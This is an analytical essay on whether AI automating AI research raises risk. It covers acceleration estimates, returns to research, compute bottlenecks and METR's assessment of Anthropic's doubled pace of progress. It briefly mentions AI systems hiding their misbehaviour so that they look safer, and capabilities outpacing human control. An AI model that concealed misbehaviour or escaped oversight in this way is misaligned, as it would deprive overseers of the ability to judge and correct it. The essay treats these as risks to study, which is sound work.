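# Does speeding up AI research make an AI capability dangerous?

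## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems by finding new methods, writing code to test them, running experiments, preparing data and training the finished models. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but the companies that build the most advanced systems now give a growing share of it to the systems themselves. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

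Coding, designing experiments and keeping training jobs running are useful skills, and none of them hurts anyone directly. Some researchers still class them as dangerous capabilities for an AI system to have. They argue that if AI helps to build AI, systems capable of serious harm will arrive earlier, leaving less time for the people working to prevent that harm. Others answer that those people can use the same skills to get more done in the time they have. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 20 of 25 AI experts questioned the year before rated the automation of AI research a "severe and urgent" risk, though a survey of 25 people is weak evidence about a whole field.

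### From an idea to a trained model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. To illustrate these stages, suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would get better at mathematics if its training data included more worked solutions.

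A researcher has to decide whether a hunch is worth testing, because a laboratory always has more hunches than it has computing time to test. This takes judgement about which ideas will work. AI systems have some of this judgement. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

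Next she turns the hunch into an experiment. She picks a small model, produces a few thousand worked solutions, writes code that trains one copy of the model with them and one without, and debugs it. An AI system can write the code, debug it and generate the data. Most of the visible progress in AI research skills has come at this stage, but Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, so less is known about how well AI systems generate and rank ideas.

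Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting a program. A large one runs on many machines, and someone must watch it for signs of failure and step in, often by rule of thumb. There is little data on how well AI systems do that. In the analysis that follows, AI systems already draw the plots and look for patterns across runs. If the worked solutions helped and the gain holds at larger scale, the company uses the method in its next big training run. Such a run can take up much of a developer's compute, the computing power it uses to train, test and run its systems, for weeks or months.

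Research engineering is the part of AI research that involves building and running code, training jobs and experiments. Most of the disagreement over AI research skills is about this part.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which can do more of the work of building the next ones. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies count any contribution from AI to improving a model, while others count only a process that runs by itself. By the looser definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. AISI treats the full form, with no human involvement, as possible in principle. The argument about risk does not need the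 full form, because a skill that shortens each project by a third would be enough to start the loop.

### Capabilities, safety and alignment research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to prevent harm from these systems. It includes filters that stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, tests for dangerous skills, monitoring of AI agents and methods for reading what goes on inside a model. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes alignment as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing by human standards" (CBS News, *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, 2026).

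The researcher with the worked solutions is doing capabilities research. If she asked instead whether the model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer, she would be doing safety research, with nearly the same code on the same machines. A single result can also serve both capabilities and safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew in part out of work on alignment. It then became a key technique behind ChatGPT (introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Paul Christiano was one of the technique's inventors.

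### Sorting technologies by their effect on risk

A capability is risk-increasing if its arrival, other things equal, raises the chance of large-scale harm from AI, and risk-reducing if it lowers that chance. These labels are predictions about consequences, so they can change with circumstances, such as who gets the capability first.

The habit of sorting technologies this way comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential, and asked what could be done about the technologies involved. He doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanorobots could be fatal. But people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps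 in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening useful ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* page notes that Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology.

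He also allowed for developments that help attack and defence equally. He called these neutral from a security point of view, unless a responsible country made them, in which case its lead over potential enemies made them an advantage. A research skill that sped up capabilities and safety work by the same factor might fit this category.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They focus on speeding up useful applications, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation, treaty verification and screening for dangerous pathogens, and put less emphasis on delaying dangerous ones. They argue that anyone can build a useful tool without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may take a consensus, because the capability will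 exist once any developer makes the breakthrough, even if others hold back. Speeding up useful tools also provokes less opposition. When AI is improving quickly, developing a protective capability a few months sooner may be enough to bring it into use before the dangerous one it counters.

They want to speed up automated safety research, among other things. They write that safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems if developers automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research. Much then depends on who gets compute for that research.

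Speeding up a capability can also bring powerful AI sooner, a downside that Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses. A negotiation tool is peripheral to AI development, so speeding it up barely changes when powerful AI arrives. But automating research in one field may help automate it in others, and then we have to weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would have been if AI had come later. Coding and research engineering are about as central to AI development as a skill can be.

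### The argument in steps

With those terms in place the case against research skills is short.

1. The skill speeds up AI research.
2. Faster AI research brings dangerous capabilities sooner.
3. Safety work does not speed up in proportion.
4. So the skill raises the chance of large-scale harm, and is a risk-increasing capability.

People use "dangerous capabilities" to mean different things. AISI names skills that can be used for good or harm, such as those that would help with offensive hacking or the misuse of biology. Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, worries more about systems able to overpower human institutions. He expects automated AI research to bring much faster gains within a year or two, and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

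Safety research speeds up "in proportion" if it speeds up by the same factor as AI research. Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away at the present pace, and AI research then triples in speed, so that the capability arrives after one year. If safety researchers also get three times as much done each month, they finish as much before it arrives as they would have in the full three years. If their output only doubles, they finish two-thirds as much, even though they are working faster than before.

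Chan and colleagues give two reasons to expect that it might. First, safety is harder to measure than capability, because a system that hides its misbehaviour can appear to be improving, and work that nobody can score reliably is hard to automate. Second, human institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and they may not speed up when AI does. AISI has since voiced a similar fear in a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read from in November 2026. It called itself "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

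A note from Forethought, which its writer describes as work in progress, goes further and calls the ability to do AI R&D "the most worrying capability". The writer argues that full automation would probably make progress keep accelerating. AI systems would then move quickly from being easy to control to a point where they might be very hard to control, and a developer could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage over its rivals. The point about rivals is a separate argument that would hold even if safety research kept up perfectly, because the danger it describes comes from the people who own the AI.

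### Uplift and acceleration

The premises about speed are easy to confuse because "AI makes research four times faster" can refer to either uplift or acceleration. Uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster a developer's AI capabilities improve than they did before.

In an invented example, a laboratory's AI systems gain ten points a year on some scale, five because it buys more compute and five because its researchers find better methods. AI agents then let each researcher get four times as much done, which is an uplift of four. Experiments still have to wait for the same machines, so better methods arrive only twice as fast and add ten points a year. Compute purchases still add five. The laboratory now gains 15 points a year instead of ten, so its acceleration is 1.5.

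Most published figures concern uplift. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that the typical estimate among 130 employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, a figure Anthropic thinks is probably too high. A similar acceleration in AI progress would be a far bigger change. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, asked forecasters to imagine a threefold acceleration, in which every year would bring as much improvement as the three years from just before ChatGPT's release to GPT-5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that six years of progress would soon fit into two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are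 generalists with strong forecasting records. These forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026.

### Where the replies strike

Almost everyone accepts that AI helps with coding, but those who reject the opening premise deny that this amounts to speeding up research. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), that no system can improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and its hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. This is a strong objection to full recursive self-improvement but a much weaker one to the premise, which claims only some speed-up with people still in charge. A stronger objection to the premise, from the *International AI Safety Report*, is that researchers work towards ambiguous goals and take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm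 improved a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) answers that automation could overcome such obstacles, but concedes that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that AI research will need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace. This could happen if improvements get harder to find each year, and it is a good reason not to treat a rising share of automated work as a sign of takeoff. I think it fails as an objection to the claim that faster research brings danger sooner, because it compares the pace of progress with the past rather than with the pace without automation. If AI that automates research only kept progress from slowing, dangerous capabilities would still arrive sooner with it than without it, even though research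 moved no faster than before (an acceleration factor of exactly one).

Another objection to the step is that developers can choose what the extra research goes into. The Forethought note recommends that governments encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis and brokering agreements ahead of anything more dangerous. That could work for narrow tools, but it seems less likely to work for a general model, whose dangerous and useful skills tend to grow together.

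The main reply disputes the premise that safety work lags. Alignment researchers also write code, run experiments and wait for results, so an agent that can do this work for a capabilities team can do it for them too. Safety work need not advance faster in every area for the reply to hold. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting, which could help predict when and how attackers will strike. If forecasting is easier to automate than the skills that help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated research would leave the world better defended at each level of that threat. The dispute is thus about relative speeds, which people can in principle measure. Chan and colleagues urge companies to track how far they have automated safety research compared with capabilities research, because there is little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much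 as it helps other teams.

Someone can accept every premise and still welcome the capability. Bostrom took a similar position in a 2002 paper, which listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world could end but also argued for getting superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which destructive nanotechnology existed without a defence. The capability would still count as risk-increasing, because that label means it raises the chance of harm from AI, and Bostrom's gains are in other risks. But his reasoning casts doubt on whether the label settles what anyone should do. It also assumes that the dangers of superintelligence are the same whenever it arrives, which people who want more time for safety work deny.

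## How a research skill turns into faster AI progress

In the hypothetical laboratory, an uplift of four produced an acceleration of only 1.5. A gain in coding speed adds even less to AI progress, because researchers do other things besides coding. How much it adds depends on a few quantities, most of which nobody has measured well.

### From faster coding to more research

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, works out what that implies for research. Thomas Kwa, who is at METR, supposes that a researcher's output depends on how much code she produces and how much other work she does, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. He combines the two with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics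 for anything that takes more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding. If AI doesn't help with her other work, eight times as much code multiplies her output by 8^β. That factor is 2 for someone who codes a third of the time and 2.8 for someone who codes half the time. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably given Anthropic's researchers an uplift above two.

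The formula assumes that extra code can substitute for other work. For example, instead of spending a day deciding which of five variants to try, a researcher can have an agent write all five. The gain is much smaller if every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. In that case, a researcher who spends a third of her time coding would finish projects only 1.4 times as fast if she coded eight times faster, because the rest of her work would take as long as before. The formula also measures code by volume, but a line written by an agent may be worth less than one that a person wrote carefully. On the other hand, Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code lowers the estimated speedup, since AI systems also analyse results and suggest ideas.

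### From more research to better models

In this calculation, researchers produce compute multipliers, which are improvements in method that give the result of a larger training run without more compute. If adding worked solutions to the training data lets a model trained on 1,000 chips match one trained on 2,000, the worked solutions are a compute multiplier of two. Effective compute is the compute in a training run times all the multipliers the developer has found.

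Effective compute is the product of training compute and compute multipliers, so its growth in doublings per year is the sum of theirs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, which is a little over two doublings. Estimates of growth in compute multipliers range from a factor of one and a half a year to a factor of ten (a little over half a doubling to three and a third), partly because they cover different stages of training and different sizes of model. Benchmark scores have tended to rise by a similar amount with each doubling of effective compute, so doublings per year are a fair measure of how fast AI improves.

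AI labour speeds up only the multipliers on training compute. The compute itself grows as fast as a company can pay for chips and power, and an agent that writes good code does little to get the company more of either in the short run.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, mostly because of AI (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the estimate, infers from that doubling how much faster the researchers themselves must be working.

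Cotra first estimates how much faster methods must improve to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If methods and compute each supplied half of the old growth, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because a half plus three halves is two. If methods supplied two-thirds of the old growth, two and a half times is enough. Cotra puts the multiplier at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

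Next she asks how much labour it takes to find multipliers that much faster. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use experiment compute, the compute that a developer spends on trying things out instead of on the final training run. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas function again, with labour and experiment compute equally important:

rate of finding multipliers = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

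With the same machines, quadrupling the labour only doubles the speed at which a laboratory finds multipliers, which is why the hypothetical laboratory gained so little from its fourfold uplift. The labour required grows with the square of the speedup, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

Equal exponents mean that 1% more labour and 1% more machines help equally. Constant exponents mean that this stays true however many ideas are waiting for each machine. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to check the first assumption. A company that spends its money well will spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, so budgets reveal roughly what the exponents are. They cite an estimate from 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. That cost excludes many experiments, so it is only a rough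 guide, but it suggests that labour's exponent could be below a half. The answer is sensitive to it:

| Labour's exponent | Labour needed to find multipliers twice as fast | Labour needed to find them three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |
| 1/2 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2/3 | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, each new multiplier took more work than the last, and developers kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more machines each year. A laboratory moving at twice the speed uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, but its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about ten after several months of faster progress.

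An uplift of ten, in her sense, is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, because ten people have to divide the work and wait for each other, so they don't get ten times as much useful work done in an hour as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

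Her figure is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence, so the match adds little support. The derivation also magnifies any error in its starting number. METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3. If methods supplied half of the old growth and AI caused the whole speed-up, that range corresponds to a labour uplift of between 2.6 and 25.

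The more reliable lesson is that progress speeds up by much less than the uplift. On Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of ten roughly doubles the pace of progress, and an uplift of 100 would make it only five and a half times as fast. At an uplift of ten, safety research therefore has to match a doubled pace, not a tenfold one.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

A one-time doubling of research speed would bring dangerous capabilities sooner by a limited amount. Research skills are more worrying than that because each speed-up could lead to another, a process called recursive self-improvement. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

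Whether the speedup compounds depends on how fast the supply of AI labour grows compared with the difficulty of finding ideas. Economists summarise this comparison in one number, the return to research, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calls r. Software efficiency is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Each time the total research effort ever put into software doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Doubling the total effort therefore makes software twice as efficient if r is one, and four times as efficient if r is two.

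To see why one is the dividing line, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month. The next doubling is harder, though. If r is one, it takes exactly twice as much research as the last, and at twice the rate of work it takes the same time. If r is two, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, so it arrives sooner. If r is a half, it takes four times as much and arrives later. Starting from a first doubling that takes a year:

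| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

So when r is above one, progress speeds up even if nobody buys more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this condition for Forethought in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they and others have estimated that software progress does not sustain itself just because earlier discoveries make later ones easier. Progress would accelerate only if AI systems did the research, so that each discovery also added to the labour force.

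The table leaves out experiments. If AI labour and experiment compute count equally and the machines for experiments are fixed, doubling software efficiency multiplies research output by only 1.4, and r has to exceed two before progress accelerates. But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new training method needs half the compute, a developer can run twice as many experiments of the same kind, and the threshold for r falls back towards one. Much of the disagreement about compounding concerns the size of this second effect.

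Taken literally, an r of two implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, argues that this kind of runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. One constraint it highlights is the generation time, the time from one improved model to the next. If each generation takes at least, say, three months of training and testing, infinite improvement cannot happen in a finite time. Each generation can still bring a larger gain than the one before, so progress could be faster than exponential and leave little time to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

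Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They set r at about one, meaning that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. With r at one, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%.

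Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In April 2026 Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because people overrate their own uplift and labour is only one of the inputs to research. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

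Over the same 16 points, an uplift of about 11 would have reached the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported roughly that much in October 2026, but their reports are weak evidence, and they were using stronger unreleased models, so the gain is spread over more points. The assumption about r may also be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than software efficiency, r is below one and the threshold is higher than 15%.

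In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note with the same title as the paper they helped write, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe these numbers as "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper was out by July 2026, months before METR published its finding of a doubling, but that finding does not refute it. A laboratory can move twice as fast because its models have become much better assistants, then slow down again as the easy ideas run out. A doubling over one year looks much the same whether r is slightly above or below one.

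### Whether compute holds it back

People who doubt that AI labour can speed up progress much most often argue that AI companies are short of compute, not researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a released model, and only 10% for final training runs. If companies already have more ideas than they have compute to test, agents that produce more ideas will add to the backlog.

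The Cobb-Douglas function understates this worry, because it lets extra labour speed up research without limit. A more pessimistic formula makes labour and compute harder to substitute for each other. If they are equally important, as in Cotra's calculation, but only half as easy to swap (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), then ten times the labour with the same compute makes the search for multipliers 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas. Adding more labour can never make the search more than twice as fast, because the experiments still have to run.

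Data on companies' past behaviour could show which formula is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled figures on labour and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the pessimistic formula's general form. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, which would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

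The November 2026 finding provides a rough test of the pessimistic formula. If more labour could at most double the rate of finding multipliers, and methods supplied half of the old growth, AI labour could raise overall progress to at most 1.5 times its old pace. METR's central estimate is that progress doubled and that about 80% of the gain was due to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. If that estimate is right, compute was not that tight a constraint at Anthropic in 2026. But the low end of METR's range, 1.3, is still compatible with the formula, and compute could become a tighter constraint later.

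Critics of the objection also point out that any such ceiling depends on where the calculation starts. For a laboratory with today's machines and one slow researcher, the same formula gives a ceiling of twice that researcher's output. Real companies with many good researchers do far better than that, so there is little reason to think that today's staff are near the limit.

Agents face another compute problem that they cannot solve by running experiments more cleverly. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that improvements in method have helped large training runs more than small ones. The compute needed for a given result in the first stage of training fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the biggest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. If many of the best methods work only at large scale, a developer will not get the full benefit of a burst of AI-written improvements until it has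 bought the chips to use them. In the extreme case, a developer that stopped buying compute would soon stop improving, however good its researchers were.

AI labour may also be good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and agents cut the compute for one of them to a tenth. Training would then need about 55% as much compute as before, and further improvements to the same process could never bring that below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model cheaper to run, and least in designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes a lot of compute. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that works on its own to a robot helping someone pick apples. Several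 prominent researchers say that such agents have so far made only the easiest improvements.

But fixed compute is an artificial assumption. Better models bring in money, developers spend it on more chips, and the chips make the next models better. This loop is slower than the software loop, but it means an r below one does not guarantee a slowdown. The loop through chips also depends on people outside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

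The most recent evidence on all these constraints comes from METR's time inside Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check it. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, and said its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

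### Why the evidence has not settled the dispute

People who have studied the question closely still disagree about which of these effects will be stronger. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants kept talking past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would go.

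Some expected AI to take over a growing share of research and multiply productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000, as faster progress overcame each obstacle. Others agreed that the share would grow but expected each gain to take so much more research than the last that capabilities would level off. In effect, they disagreed about whether r is above one.

Another view does not depend on r. AI might automate coding and running experiments but fail at other work, such as inventing new research programmes. Progress would then depend on how fast people could do the remaining work. This follows from Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. A more optimistic version, for anyone who wants people to stay involved, is that researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do. Progress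 could then be very fast with people still at the centre of it.

New data may not settle this disagreement, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. In 2025, AI systems had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take that as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect fast progress take it as a sign that progress will continue. Sceptics reply that the tasks automated first are the ones that are easy to describe and check, and that the rest will be harder.

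METR's report of a doubling, 16 months after the workshop, counts against the view that AI would barely speed up research by 2026. But sceptics who believe in Amdahl's law or falling returns can accept a doubling, since both allow for a large early gain followed by a slowdown. Telling the views apart requires knowing whether the pace keeps rising as models improve, which one year's data cannot show.

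Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which also predates the November finding, estimates that fully automating AI research would initially speed up software progress to between 2 and 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a median of 8. The estimate is based partly on surveys of researchers and a Cobb-Douglas calculation like Cotra's, so it is open to the same doubts about how much experiment compute matters.

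Even a large acceleration in AI research might not improve every kind of capability. Toner and colleagues report that some participants thought an AI able to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would first need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. In that case, large effects outside AI companies would lag behind highly automated AI research, giving governments some time to respond.

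Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, especially in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Checking whether a break-in to a computer system has worked is about as easy as checking whether a program runs. Developing a biological weapon, by contrast, takes slow physical experiments, so faster AI research would probably bring forward the danger from hacking more than the danger from biological weapons.

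## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Several of the calculations so far start from an estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that AI companies rarely show to outsiders. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind it.

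### What METR did at Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of the findings. Anthropic showed the evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute it used for training, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code, spending on agents and its own measures of how much its training methods had improved. They also interviewed about 15 members of staff, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed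 up its own development?*

METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on compute, so some other input would have to grow a great deal to make up for both. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

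Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a good reason for outsiders to take the team's estimate seriously, since it probably saw persuasive evidence that changed its mind.

### The benchmark scores

Outsiders can examine one part of the evidence, an index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used to work out whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic never released a model, METR could date it by the day most employees got access.

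The evidence for a lasting speedup depends heavily on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Suppose scores normally rise ten points a year, and one unusually good model adds ten extra points at once. Scores will rise 20 points that year, but only ten the next. If scores instead keep rising at the faster rate, a one-time jump is a less likely explanation. Brinsa reports that the newest models made a lasting change look more plausible.

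The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions that turn benchmark results into points. If a model goes from solving 90% of a benchmark to solving 95%, the size of that improvement depends on how much harder the last few tasks are than the rest. This matters more as models approach full marks, which Anthropic's now do on a growing number of benchmarks. Under other assumptions about the spread of difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would barely be an acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone don't establish a doubling.

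The ratio also depends on Anthropic's earlier pace, and METR concedes that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier pace was a third faster than the scores indicate, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4, which is also what METR got when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap between the Anthropic-only ratio and the all-developer one. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record could be the better guide.

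METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Progress on these can be faster than progress on ordinary work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. However, the evaluators say the growth of AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Benchmark progress is probably a better guide to dangers such as hacking, where success is easy to check, than to whether an AI system could run a research programme.

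### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Companies train each new generation of models with more compute than the last, so a faster rise in compute could have caused the whole acceleration without any help from AI. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that the growth in compute did not speed up, so something else must have caused the acceleration.

The finding does not cover extra compute for experiments, which would also help researchers find better methods, even if the final training runs grew at the old rate. Mother Jones reports a related objection from critics, who point out that recent gains in capability came with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue. This is a strong reason to doubt that the doubled pace will last, but a weaker reason to doubt that the pace doubled, because money and computing power were also pouring in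 during the earlier period.

Apart from compute, the most likely causes of the acceleration are AI and additional staff. One Anthropic researcher told the evaluators that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that staff had no consensus about AI's share. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Any estimate of AI's share relies on judgement, because nobody can observe Anthropic with the same staff and chips but no AI. The 80% describes the pace in October 2026, not the whole year before it. If AI's share was smaller at the start of that year, AI caused less than 80% of the extra progress Anthropic made over those 12 months.

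According to Brinsa, one researcher said in an interview that a single idea could once take a day or two of coding, which put people off some experiments, and that they now try far more of them. Kwa assumed this kind of substitution when he treated extra code as a partial replacement for other work. According to METR, AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described early signs that this could change soon.

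### Why reports of a twelvefold uplift are weak evidence

In October, Anthropic's staff reported an average twelvefold uplift in informal Slack polls, where they voted by clicking on emoji. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

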